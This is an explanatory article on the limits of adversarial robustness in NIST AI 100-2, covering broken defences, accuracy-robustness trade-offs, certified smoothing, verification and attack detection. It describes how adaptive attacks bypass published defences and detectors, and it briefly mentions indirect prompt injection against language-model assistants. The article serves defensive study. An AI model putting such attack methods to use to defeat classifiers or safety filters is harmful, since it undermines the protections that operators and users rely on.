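# Theoretical limits on adversarial robustness in NIST AI 100-2

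## What does NIST AI 100-2 say about the limits of robustness, and what changed in 2025?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker may corrupt a model's training data, extract private records from a trained model, or alter an input so that the model gets it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference work on the field, NIST AI 100-2, which contains a taxonomy of attacks, a glossary, a review of known defences and a closing chapter on unsolved problems. One of these problems, headed "Theoretical Limitations on Adversarial Robustness" in both editions so far, is that mathematical results seem to limit what any defence can achieve.

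*Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) is the first edition, NIST AI 100-2e2023 (E2023). Apostol Vassilev works at NIST and Alina Oprea at Northeastern University; their two co-authors came from Robust Intelligence. The second edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025 (E2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), added one author each from the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Both editions are voluntary guidance, but their wording matters because NIST intends other standards to build on them. Vassilev's conference slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), list compliance-checking products among the uses of the index of attacks introduced in E2025.

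Both editions cover predictive AI, which sorts inputs into categories or estimates numbers, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Their basic vocabulary comes from predictive AI.

### An altered stop sign

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For example, Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs that made a classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category) misread them. They also mention stop signs that models mistook for speed limit signs.

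Evaluating a defence requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. For digital images, the threat model usually caps the size of the change at a perturbation radius, ε, whose meaning depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Shifting every value by 0.01 makes a change of ℓ∞ size 0.01 and ℓ2 size √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Turning one black value white also makes a change of ℓ2 size 1, but its ℓ∞ size is 1, a hundred times larger than before. A defence that withstands every change within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 may therefore still fail against a single white dot, and a sticker could well exceed both that radius and an ℓ2 radius of 1.

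For a classifier f, an input x with true label y and a radius ε, the attacker wants an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no such x′ exists. Researchers cannot try every x′, so they run attacks instead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard attack, which starts from a random point within the radius. At each of perhaps a thousand iterations, it computes the direction in which a small step most increases the model's error, takes that step, and moves back inside the radius if the step led out of it.

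A successful attack shows that a model is not robust on that input. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. People trust an empirical defence because the attacks tried so far have failed against it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model changes the output. The share of inputs with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy under that threat model.

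### The missing proofs

NIST objects that nearly all defences in use are empirical. NIST AI 100-2 E2023 (Vassilev and colleagues) contrasts them with modern cryptography, which relies on algorithms that are secure "in an information-theoretic sense", so engineers only need to implement them well ("no small task"). The widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, and impossibility results that limit common defences have started to appear. Progress on defences therefore tends to be "empirical and limited in nature", and designing them is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

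The comparison with cryptography is loose, because most deployed cryptography has no information-theoretic guarantee, meaning one that holds however much computing power the attacker has. The one-time pad does have one. The sender combines a message with a secret random key of the same length and never reuses the key, so the result reveals nothing about the message except its length. RSA, a long-established public-key system, can be broken by anyone who can factor a sufficiently large number, and its users assume that nobody can do so in a reasonable time. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, does not even have a proof that ties its security to a well-known hard problem. Cryptographers came to trust it because years of attempts to break it failed, which is much the same kind of empirical evidence that NIST finds inadequate in machine learning.

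E2025 revises the passage to say that cryptography "often" relies on information-theoretic security, and explains the term as covering algorithms that "can be formally proven to ensure security under certain conditions". That is a fair description of provable security in general, but "information-theoretic" has a narrower meaning. The broad definition also creates a new difficulty, because machine learning does have proofs of this kind, and E2025 lists some of them. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, gives what E2025 calls "provable robustness" against ℓ2 attacks, even for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, bounds what an attacker can learn about any one person's record.

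The field has some proofs, but no guarantee that holds across attacks. A smoothing certificate applies to one distance, up to one radius, for some inputs, and it gives no protection if the attacker uses stickers or has tampered with the training data. Cryptographers can also usually define exactly what counts as a break, an advantage that neither edition brings out in this comparison. Nobody has a formula for "a person would still see a stop sign", so researchers use the radius ε as a stand-in.

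### Defences published and then broken

NIST's pessimism also rests on the field's record. In E2023, Vassilev and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers test defences against weak attackers and stronger attacks then break them, "a process that appears to iterate in perpetuity". They cite ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, all of which Carlini and Wagner bypassed, and seven defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Their most telling case comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented all thirteen defences they took from recent editions of the three main machine learning conferences.

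The inventors of the thirteen defences had mostly done what critics asked and tested them against adaptive attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and bound only by the threat model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But the tests were too weak, often because a team had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

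One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the model's output changes abruptly and the standard attack can't find a useful direction by following the steepest increase in error. The defence then looks strong because the attack fails, even though the adversarial examples still exist. For defences that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack could sometimes do better by using only the scores the model returns instead of its internal gradients.

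The team chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so breaking all thirteen does not establish a failure rate for the whole literature. They did not pick cases by outcome, though, and the researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked (the remaining team did not reply). More importantly, the team diagnosed the problem as "methodological rather than technical", since the tools for a proper test already existed. They do not say that the underlying ideas are worthless. They also note that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), which provides some robustness on its own, became less robust when combined with several of the defences. The thirteen cases are strong evidence that researchers overrate their own defences, but NIST needs theorems to support the claim that no defence can exist.

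*Auto-ART* (2026), which introduces an open-source testing tool, still describes a repeating cycle of optimistic claims and collapses, and attributes it to how defences are evaluated. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images were. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks have bypassed, but doubts that outsiders will test language model defences as thoroughly, because the attacks cost so much to run. If that is right, a drop in publicly reported bypasses would not show that defences had improved.

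### What the second edition changed

The 2025 edition (E2025) keeps the sentence about broken defences but drops the closing words about perpetuity. NIST gives no reason for the cut, but it is defensible because no finite record could show that a process goes on forever. Several other passages on the limits of robustness also changed.

| Subject | Vassilev and colleagues, E2023 | Vassilev and colleagues, E2025 |
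|---|---|---|
| Place of the limits | One of seven challenges, in a mixed section of about three pages | One of three "key challenges", in a section of one page |
| What is lacking | "information-theoretically secure" algorithms | "theoretically secure" algorithms |
| Designing defences | "presently" ad hoc and fallible | Ad hoc and fallible, without "presently" |
| Detecting adversarial examples | As hard as robust classification, "up to computational complexity and a factor of 2" in the radius | As hard as robust classification, with no qualifier |
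| Maximising all attributes of trustworthy AI | "not possible" | "may not be possible" |
| Full robustness | No general verdict in the chapter on challenges | "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions" |

The 2025 edition is better organized. In E2023, the section on theoretical limits also covers chatbots, pre-release testing, the shortage of reliable benchmarks and open questions about privacy, and includes the remark that "the race between developers and adversaries has begun", so the theory is hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues moved the benchmarks to a section on evaluation (4.1.3) and put the trade-offs between desirable properties in another (4.1.1). The section on limits (4.1.2) now covers only the lack of secure algorithms, the difficulty of detecting attacks, and the cost of formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a program or network).

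The wording changes in different directions, and on trade-offs the second edition is more careful. Vassilev and colleagues now illustrate the choice between accuracy and robustness with a Pareto diagram. Suppose model A has 95% ordinary accuracy and 20% robust accuracy, model B has 90% and 50%, and model C has 88% and 45%. C is a bad choice because B is more accurate on both measures. Neither A nor B is better on both, so an organisation has to choose between them based on what it values. The diagram leaves open that some task might have a single best model, which fits the softer wording "may not be possible". Elsewhere, however, E2025 still calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent".

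E2025 is less careful than E2023 about detection. It drops a qualifier that was part of the theorem: the equivalence ignores how long the computation takes, and it halves the radius. Without the qualifier, the claim sounds stronger than the theorem, and a reader of E2025 alone would not know that anything was missing. Dropping "presently" has a similar but smaller effect, because it makes a remark about the state of the art sound closer to a permanent limit. Both changes may have been made to shorten the sentences.

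The second edition's softer wording on trade-offs does not seem to reflect a change of mind. In slides that cite an April 2025 essay, and so postdate that edition, Vassilev still writes that it is "impossible to simultaneously maximize" the attributes of trustworthy AI, and that impossibility results make security "intractable". In December 2025, Vassilev (2025) extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the rules that screen a chatbot's prompts, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

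The last three words of the new general verdict matter most. Full robustness is trivially impossible against an attacker who may change anything, because the attacker can replace a stop sign with a speed limit sign, and a classifier that still answered "stop" would be wrong. Every guarantee needs some assumption about the attacker, here as in cryptography. It matters which assumptions are enough and whether they hold outside the laboratory, but Vassilev and colleagues do not list these assumptions.

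No later edition seems to have appeared. The slides describe plans for annual maintenance and a future "e202X", but the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, still describes the March 2025 edition after an analyst's update in May 2026.

### What NIST tells organisations to do about it

E2025 has a new section, 4.2.5, on managing risk when defences come without proofs. In it, Vassilev and colleagues cite two results on language models, one showing that it is impossible to catch every forbidden output and one showing that prompts can trigger any behaviour a model has not entirely lost. They still see value in testing, because attacking a model before release can close off many routes and make the remaining ones too difficult for would-be attackers' effort or skill. Their reasoning depends on the fact that a proof that a successful attack exists does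 not show how to find it or how hard it is to find. But they add that organisations which build models with dangerous capabilities, or trust models with high-stakes decisions, may need measures "beyond adversarial testing".

The section does not spell these measures out, and it explicitly leaves aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system at all. E2023 had already drawn a similar lesson from the limits on filtering language models, and suggested more concrete measures, namely controlled gateways to the model along with ordinary cybersecurity mechanisms. The most practical advice in E2025 is on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Since no current defence stops every such attack, E2025 suggests that designers may assume some will succeed and limit the damage in advance, for instance by dividing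 the work among several models with different permissions. An email assistant could use one model to read incoming messages and allow only another to send mail.

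## How much robustness can be guaranteed for a classifier, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. A standard network classified 92.2% of ordinary images correctly, but none when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range (an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255). Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% and cut ordinary accuracy to 79.6%. NIST calls this trade-off inherent, which Tsipras and colleagues proved for one artificial task.

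### One reliable feature and 900 weak ones

In the artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 0.9, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But averaging 900 of them divides the standard deviation by 30 and leaves the mean at 0.1y, which is now three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time, and a classifier that uses it can ignore the first feature.

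An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can subtract 0.2y from every weak feature. The average then centres on −0.1y, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 90% accuracy, since a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that holds however a classifier combines the features. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p) when ε is at least 2η. Suppose an input has label +1 and a correct first feature, and the attacker shifts its weak features. The result looks exactly like an untouched input with label −1 and a wrong first feature, so the classifier must give both the same answer. Answering +1 is correct for the attacked input but wrong for the untouched one. The first case covers 90% of inputs and the second covers 10%, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows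 at most nine points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 9% robust accuracy, and one with 95% can have at most 45%. More training data would not change this, because the limit comes from the task itself.

### Are real images like that?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) replies that real image classes are too far apart for this argument to apply. Suppose that images of different classes always differ by at least 2r, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Moving an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to all such changes.

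They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels in four datasets. A distance of twice the perturbation radius is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on those images. The distance was 0.21 for CIFAR-10, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was three times the radius after they excluded three faulty images. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods.

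The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem requires a gap between classes across all the images that could occur, and Yang and colleagues could only check the ones in the datasets. In high dimensions, even random points tend to be far apart. A sample of 50,000 inputs from the artificial task above would pass the same test, because any two inputs with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some weak feature, which is fifteen times the attacker's radius. Yet no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues point out that the task's classes are not truly separated, because normal noise can take any value, but a finite sample would not reveal this. They acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect robustness beyond the data.

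Their training experiments are more persuasive. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of test images, so its robustness failed to generalize. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped with this. In one SVHN comparison, it raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the original network can't have been at an inherent limit. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses the amount of training data. These results fit NIST's phrase "may not be possible" better than its word "inherent".

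### How far is an input from the nearest mistake?

A different argument starts from the mistakes that every real classifier makes. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all points lie close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. As a result, almost all points lie close to any region that is not tiny, a property called concentration of measure. For example, if a classifier errs on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, then 99% of all points lie within about 0.084 of an error, however the errors are arranged.

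Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this geometry into a bound for data that do not cover the sphere evenly. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of an n-dimensional sphere. A random member of it is either misclassified or within ε of a point that the classifier assigns elsewhere, with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

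where V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. The exponential term shrinks quickly as n grows, so for moderate V nearly every input is vulnerable.

For real images, V may be enormous. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and with a large enough V the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone does not make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels raises the dimension, but the change needed to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the image. Their result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is informative for ℓ2 changes but nearly uninformative for small ℓ∞ changes. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on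 the data, the attacker and the distance. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses related geometry to prove that image networks with random weights have adversarial examples, but the proof does not cover trained networks.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured how concentrated real images are by searching for a set that contains at least 5% of images and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's radius. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they found a set that covered 5.9% of test images and grew to only 18.1% when they added everything within the radius. A classifier that erred only on that set would have a robust accuracy of about 82%. They repeated the search with a set about as large as the ordinary error of a leading adversarially trained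 network. That set grew to 29%, whereas attacks on the network succeeded on 53% of images, so concentration could not explain most of the network's weakness.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a better search method and lowered the estimate from 18.1% to 6.3%, so concentration hardly limits robustness on this dataset. But nobody knows how to train a classifier whose mistakes all fall in the kind of region the search found. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the measurement ignores the labels and so gives an unrealistic limit.

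### Certifying an answer by adding noise

So far, the theorems do not rule out a robust and accurate image classifier. Proving that a particular classifier is robust is a separate problem, and randomized smoothing is the most widely used method for large networks. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the standard procedure, which follows a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues:

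1. Choose any base classifier and a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the input and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value of every copy.
3. Run the base classifier on each copy and return the most common answer.
4. From the votes, calculate a number p such that the true probability of that answer is at least p, with high confidence (typically 99.9%).
5. If p exceeds 0.5, certify that no change smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p) in ℓ2 distance alters the smoothed answer. If it doesn't, abstain.

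Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R = 0.64.

The proof works for any base classifier because it assumes the one most vulnerable to the attack. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud. The vote falls fastest if a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's move, separates the winning answer from the rest. If 90% of the cloud lies on the winning side, its centre is 1.28σ from the boundary, and the attacker has to move the input that far before the vote drops to half.

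The guarantee takes a lot of computation, usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network for each input, according to Lin and colleagues. The number of runs also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is only about 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With ten times as many copies, the limit is still only 3.8σ. Certifying larger changes requires adding more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

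### Why large images get tiny ℓ∞ guarantees

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, the ℓ2 size of the change is 388 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.64/388 = 0.00165, or about 0.4 of one grey level out of 255. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.

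Noise with a different shape can't do much better, as three papers from 2020 showed, by Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Greg Yang and colleagues (a different Yang from the one above). Smoothing works only if the noise hides the attacker's change. Suppose the attacker randomly adds or subtracts ε at each of d values. Someone who knows the pattern can multiply each value of the combined change and noise by the matching sign and add up the results. The attacker's change contributes εd to the total, while noise of typical size s mostly cancels out and contributes about s√d. Unless s is at least about ε√d, the total reveals the change, and some base classifier could use it to switch its answer.

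For a 224 × 224 image and ε = 8/255, the noise would have to be about 12 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would leave little of the image intact. The argument holds for noise of any shape, so the conversion from ℓ2 is not the only reason the ℓ∞ guarantee is tiny. The argument applies to certificates that rely only on the votes, and a proof that also uses the network's weights can avoid its limit.

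### Checking the network itself

Exact verification uses a network's weights to determine whether any input within the radius changes the answer. Many networks consist of units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once it is fixed which of the two each unit does, the network is linear and standard methods can check it. But a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, delays fixing each unit until necessary and so avoids checking most of the patterns. It could handle 300-unit networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

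Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. You can easily confirm a successful attack by running the network on it, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. This result applies to the worst case, and some networks are much easier to verify than others. Even so, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes exact verification as typically limited to smaller models.

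A network can also be designed so that its robustness is easy to prove. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does. If the top score leads the next by 1, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer, because each score would move by less than 0.5. Checking this takes one run of the network, but the constraint lowers accuracy. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues list 35.0% certified accuracy (the share of inputs with a correct and certified answer) for a 2023 network of this kind by Hu and colleagues. The smoothing baseline of Zargarbashi and colleagues, which used a somewhat different network, reached 56.1% with 2,000 runs per image.

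### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees nothing about attacks outside its threat model, such as stickers. Yang and colleagues warn that distances between pixel values cover "only a small portion of the space of possible attacks". A classifier may well resist changes beyond the certified radius, but the certificate gives no reason to expect it.

Some inputs also get no useful certificate, but this does not show that an attack exists, since the proof may be too weak. A certified answer is stable but not necessarily correct. For example, a classifier that called everything a stop sign would be perfectly stable. In the smoothing baseline just mentioned, 70.1% of images had certified answers but only 56.1% had certified correct ones, so the method certified a wrong answer for about one image in seven.

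### Certified and empirical accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports recent certified accuracies for ImageNet. Its method estimates the best noise level for each image and also certifies that estimate. The paper compares the method with smoothing at a single noise level and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. An ℓ2 radius of 2.0 corresponds to turning four black values white.

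| Method | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single noise level, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Single noise level, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Doubling the noise lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 18 points but makes it possible to certify robustness at a radius of 2.0. The new method doesn't require a single noise level for all images, and it beats Multiscale at the middle radii. But ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 does better than both at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, so the overall limits have improved less than the reported gains over Multiscale suggest. The proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

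Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report a higher figure on CIFAR-10, 36.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, against 28.6% for the best single noise level in Sun and colleagues' comparison. But their proof seems flawed. They argue that each block of the network at most doubles distances and conclude that the whole stack also at most doubles them, but ten such blocks could multiply a distance by 1,024. Unless someone repairs this step, the figure should not count as certified.

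Empirical accuracies are much higher than certified ones. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 under a strong set of standard attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They estimated that people would reach only about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show the original object. On images this small, an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 covers every change within that ℓ∞ radius, and Sun and colleagues certify 8.8% accuracy at that ℓ2 radius. Networks designed for ℓ∞ proofs do better on CIFAR-10, but they scale poorly. Better proofs or better attacks could narrow the gap between certified and empirical accuracy.

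Other recent work reduces the computation smoothing needs, usually by weakening its guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs with a formula that approximates how noise affects the network. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, but the certificate is only as good as the approximation. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut certification to one run, plus 50 to choose the answer, but they guarantee only that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% will be approved even though an attack has changed the answer. An attacker who can choose which images to attack might concentrate on that 5%.

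Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found that the standard formula can certify too large a radius when a system discards noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and counts votes only among the rest. If the system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest agree, p looks like 0.9, although only 9% of all copies gave that answer. In one of their examples, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but moving the input by 0.11 changes the answer. They found similar failures in a filter that other researchers had released. Their correction counts the discarded copies in the total, which gives a valid radius of 0.10 in the same example.

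## Can a system detect that it is under attack?

A classifier that can't label an altered image correctly might still be able to detect the alteration and reject the image. This looks easier, and researchers turned to it after most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them.

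One detector was a network retrained with an extra category for adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks designed against the original network. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network directly. They succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Against adaptive attacks like this one, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Attackers who knew only the type of detector could also succeed by training their own copy and attacking it.

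### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Here, a detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust on an input x at radius ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version of x within distance ε. Rejecting x itself counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

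Suppose a detector is robust on x at radius ε, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. This procedure recovers the correct label:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that point.

The search always finds a point that the detector accepts, because x is such a point and is within ε/2 of x̂. It may find a different point, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The detector correctly labels every point it accepts within that distance of x. The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the detector's at ε.

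Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector for radius ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. If an attacker moves x by ε, the midpoint is within ε/2 of both x and the altered input. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector rejects the altered input if its label is wrong. However, the detector also rejects unaltered inputs near a class boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

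A classifier built from a detector handles changes only half as large and requires an infeasible search. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. Faster search methods exist, but they may miss the points that the detector accepts. Vassilev and colleagues therefore overstate the result in E2025 when they call detection "equivalent to robust classification" without the first edition's qualifier. A fast detector could still exist for a task that has no fast robust classifier.

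Information-theoretic limits do apply to detectors. If no classifier can be robust at radius ε, no detector can be robust at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper has ε/2 instead of 2ε, apparently by mistake.) In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones, detection doesn't help even at ε. A detector could reject every input whose reliable feature disagrees with the weak ones, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs would then be no higher than the reliable feature's. A classifier that uses only that feature does equally well without rejecting anything.

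### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the proof to check claims about 14 published detectors. He compared each detector's claimed robust accuracy at ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector supposedly had 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, but the best classifier reached only 30% at 1.45. Another supposedly resisted most changes of ℓ2 size 8.9 to handwritten digits. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the original image with one of a different digit.

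This check can't prove a claim false, because the implied classifier needs too much computation for anyone to build it and compare. Tramèr relies on evidence that a shortage of training data, rather than computing power, limits robustness today. A simpler reason for doubt was that most inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of those detectors.

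The factor of two seems to hold in practice for certified defences. A certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, so the option to reject roughly doubled the radius at similar accuracy. The proof doesn't apply to stickers, because it requires a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not have this property.

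### Inputs from an unfamiliar source

An attacker can also submit an input unlike the training data, such as an X-ray sent to a road-sign classifier. Such out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are hard to detect because the system learns only from ordinary inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the 2022 paper that NIST cites on this problem. They call OOD detection learnable if some training method gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error, given enough ordinary data. The method must do so for every source of OOD inputs under consideration, however common those inputs are.

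Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and foreign ones from 0.8 to 1.8. An input of 0.9 could be either. If 10% of all inputs are foreign, accepting everything between 0.8 and 1 misclassifies 2% of inputs, while rejecting it all misclassifies 18%. If 90% are foreign, these figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so no training method can make the better choice in both. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap always creates this problem if the available rules include one that makes no errors on ordinary inputs and one that makes none on foreign inputs. When there is only one ordinary class, the rules "accept everything" and "reject everything" meet this condition.

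A task that isn't learnable in this sense may still allow a useful detector. In the example, a rule that accepts only inputs from 0 to 1 catches 80% of foreign inputs and never raises a false alarm, but it isn't the best rule when foreign inputs are common. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that overlap need not prevent learning if the share of foreign inputs is known in advance.

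Detection may not be learnable even if foreign inputs never overlap with ordinary ones, because they could lie in the gaps between training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no method works for all non-overlapping sources, even with as many examples as each case requires, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance if foreign inputs are always more than a known distance τ from ordinary ones. The system can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the training set grows. In the worst case, though, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so the guarantee is of little use for images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do well on benchmarks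 because the test data happen to be well behaved.

These results assume that foreign inputs come from a fixed source that does not depend on the detector. An attacker can instead search for inputs that the detector wrongly accepts and send only those. The distance rule would work against an attacker whose inputs had to be more than τ from ordinary data, but a slightly altered stop sign is much closer than that.

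### Abstaining on a whole batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that covers both altered and foreign inputs, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The system must be allowed to abstain, and it must see a whole batch of inputs before it answers. It first trains a classifier, h, in the usual way. The attacker, who knows h and the training data, then submits any batch of inputs. The system looks for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch, and rejects the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more such classifiers.

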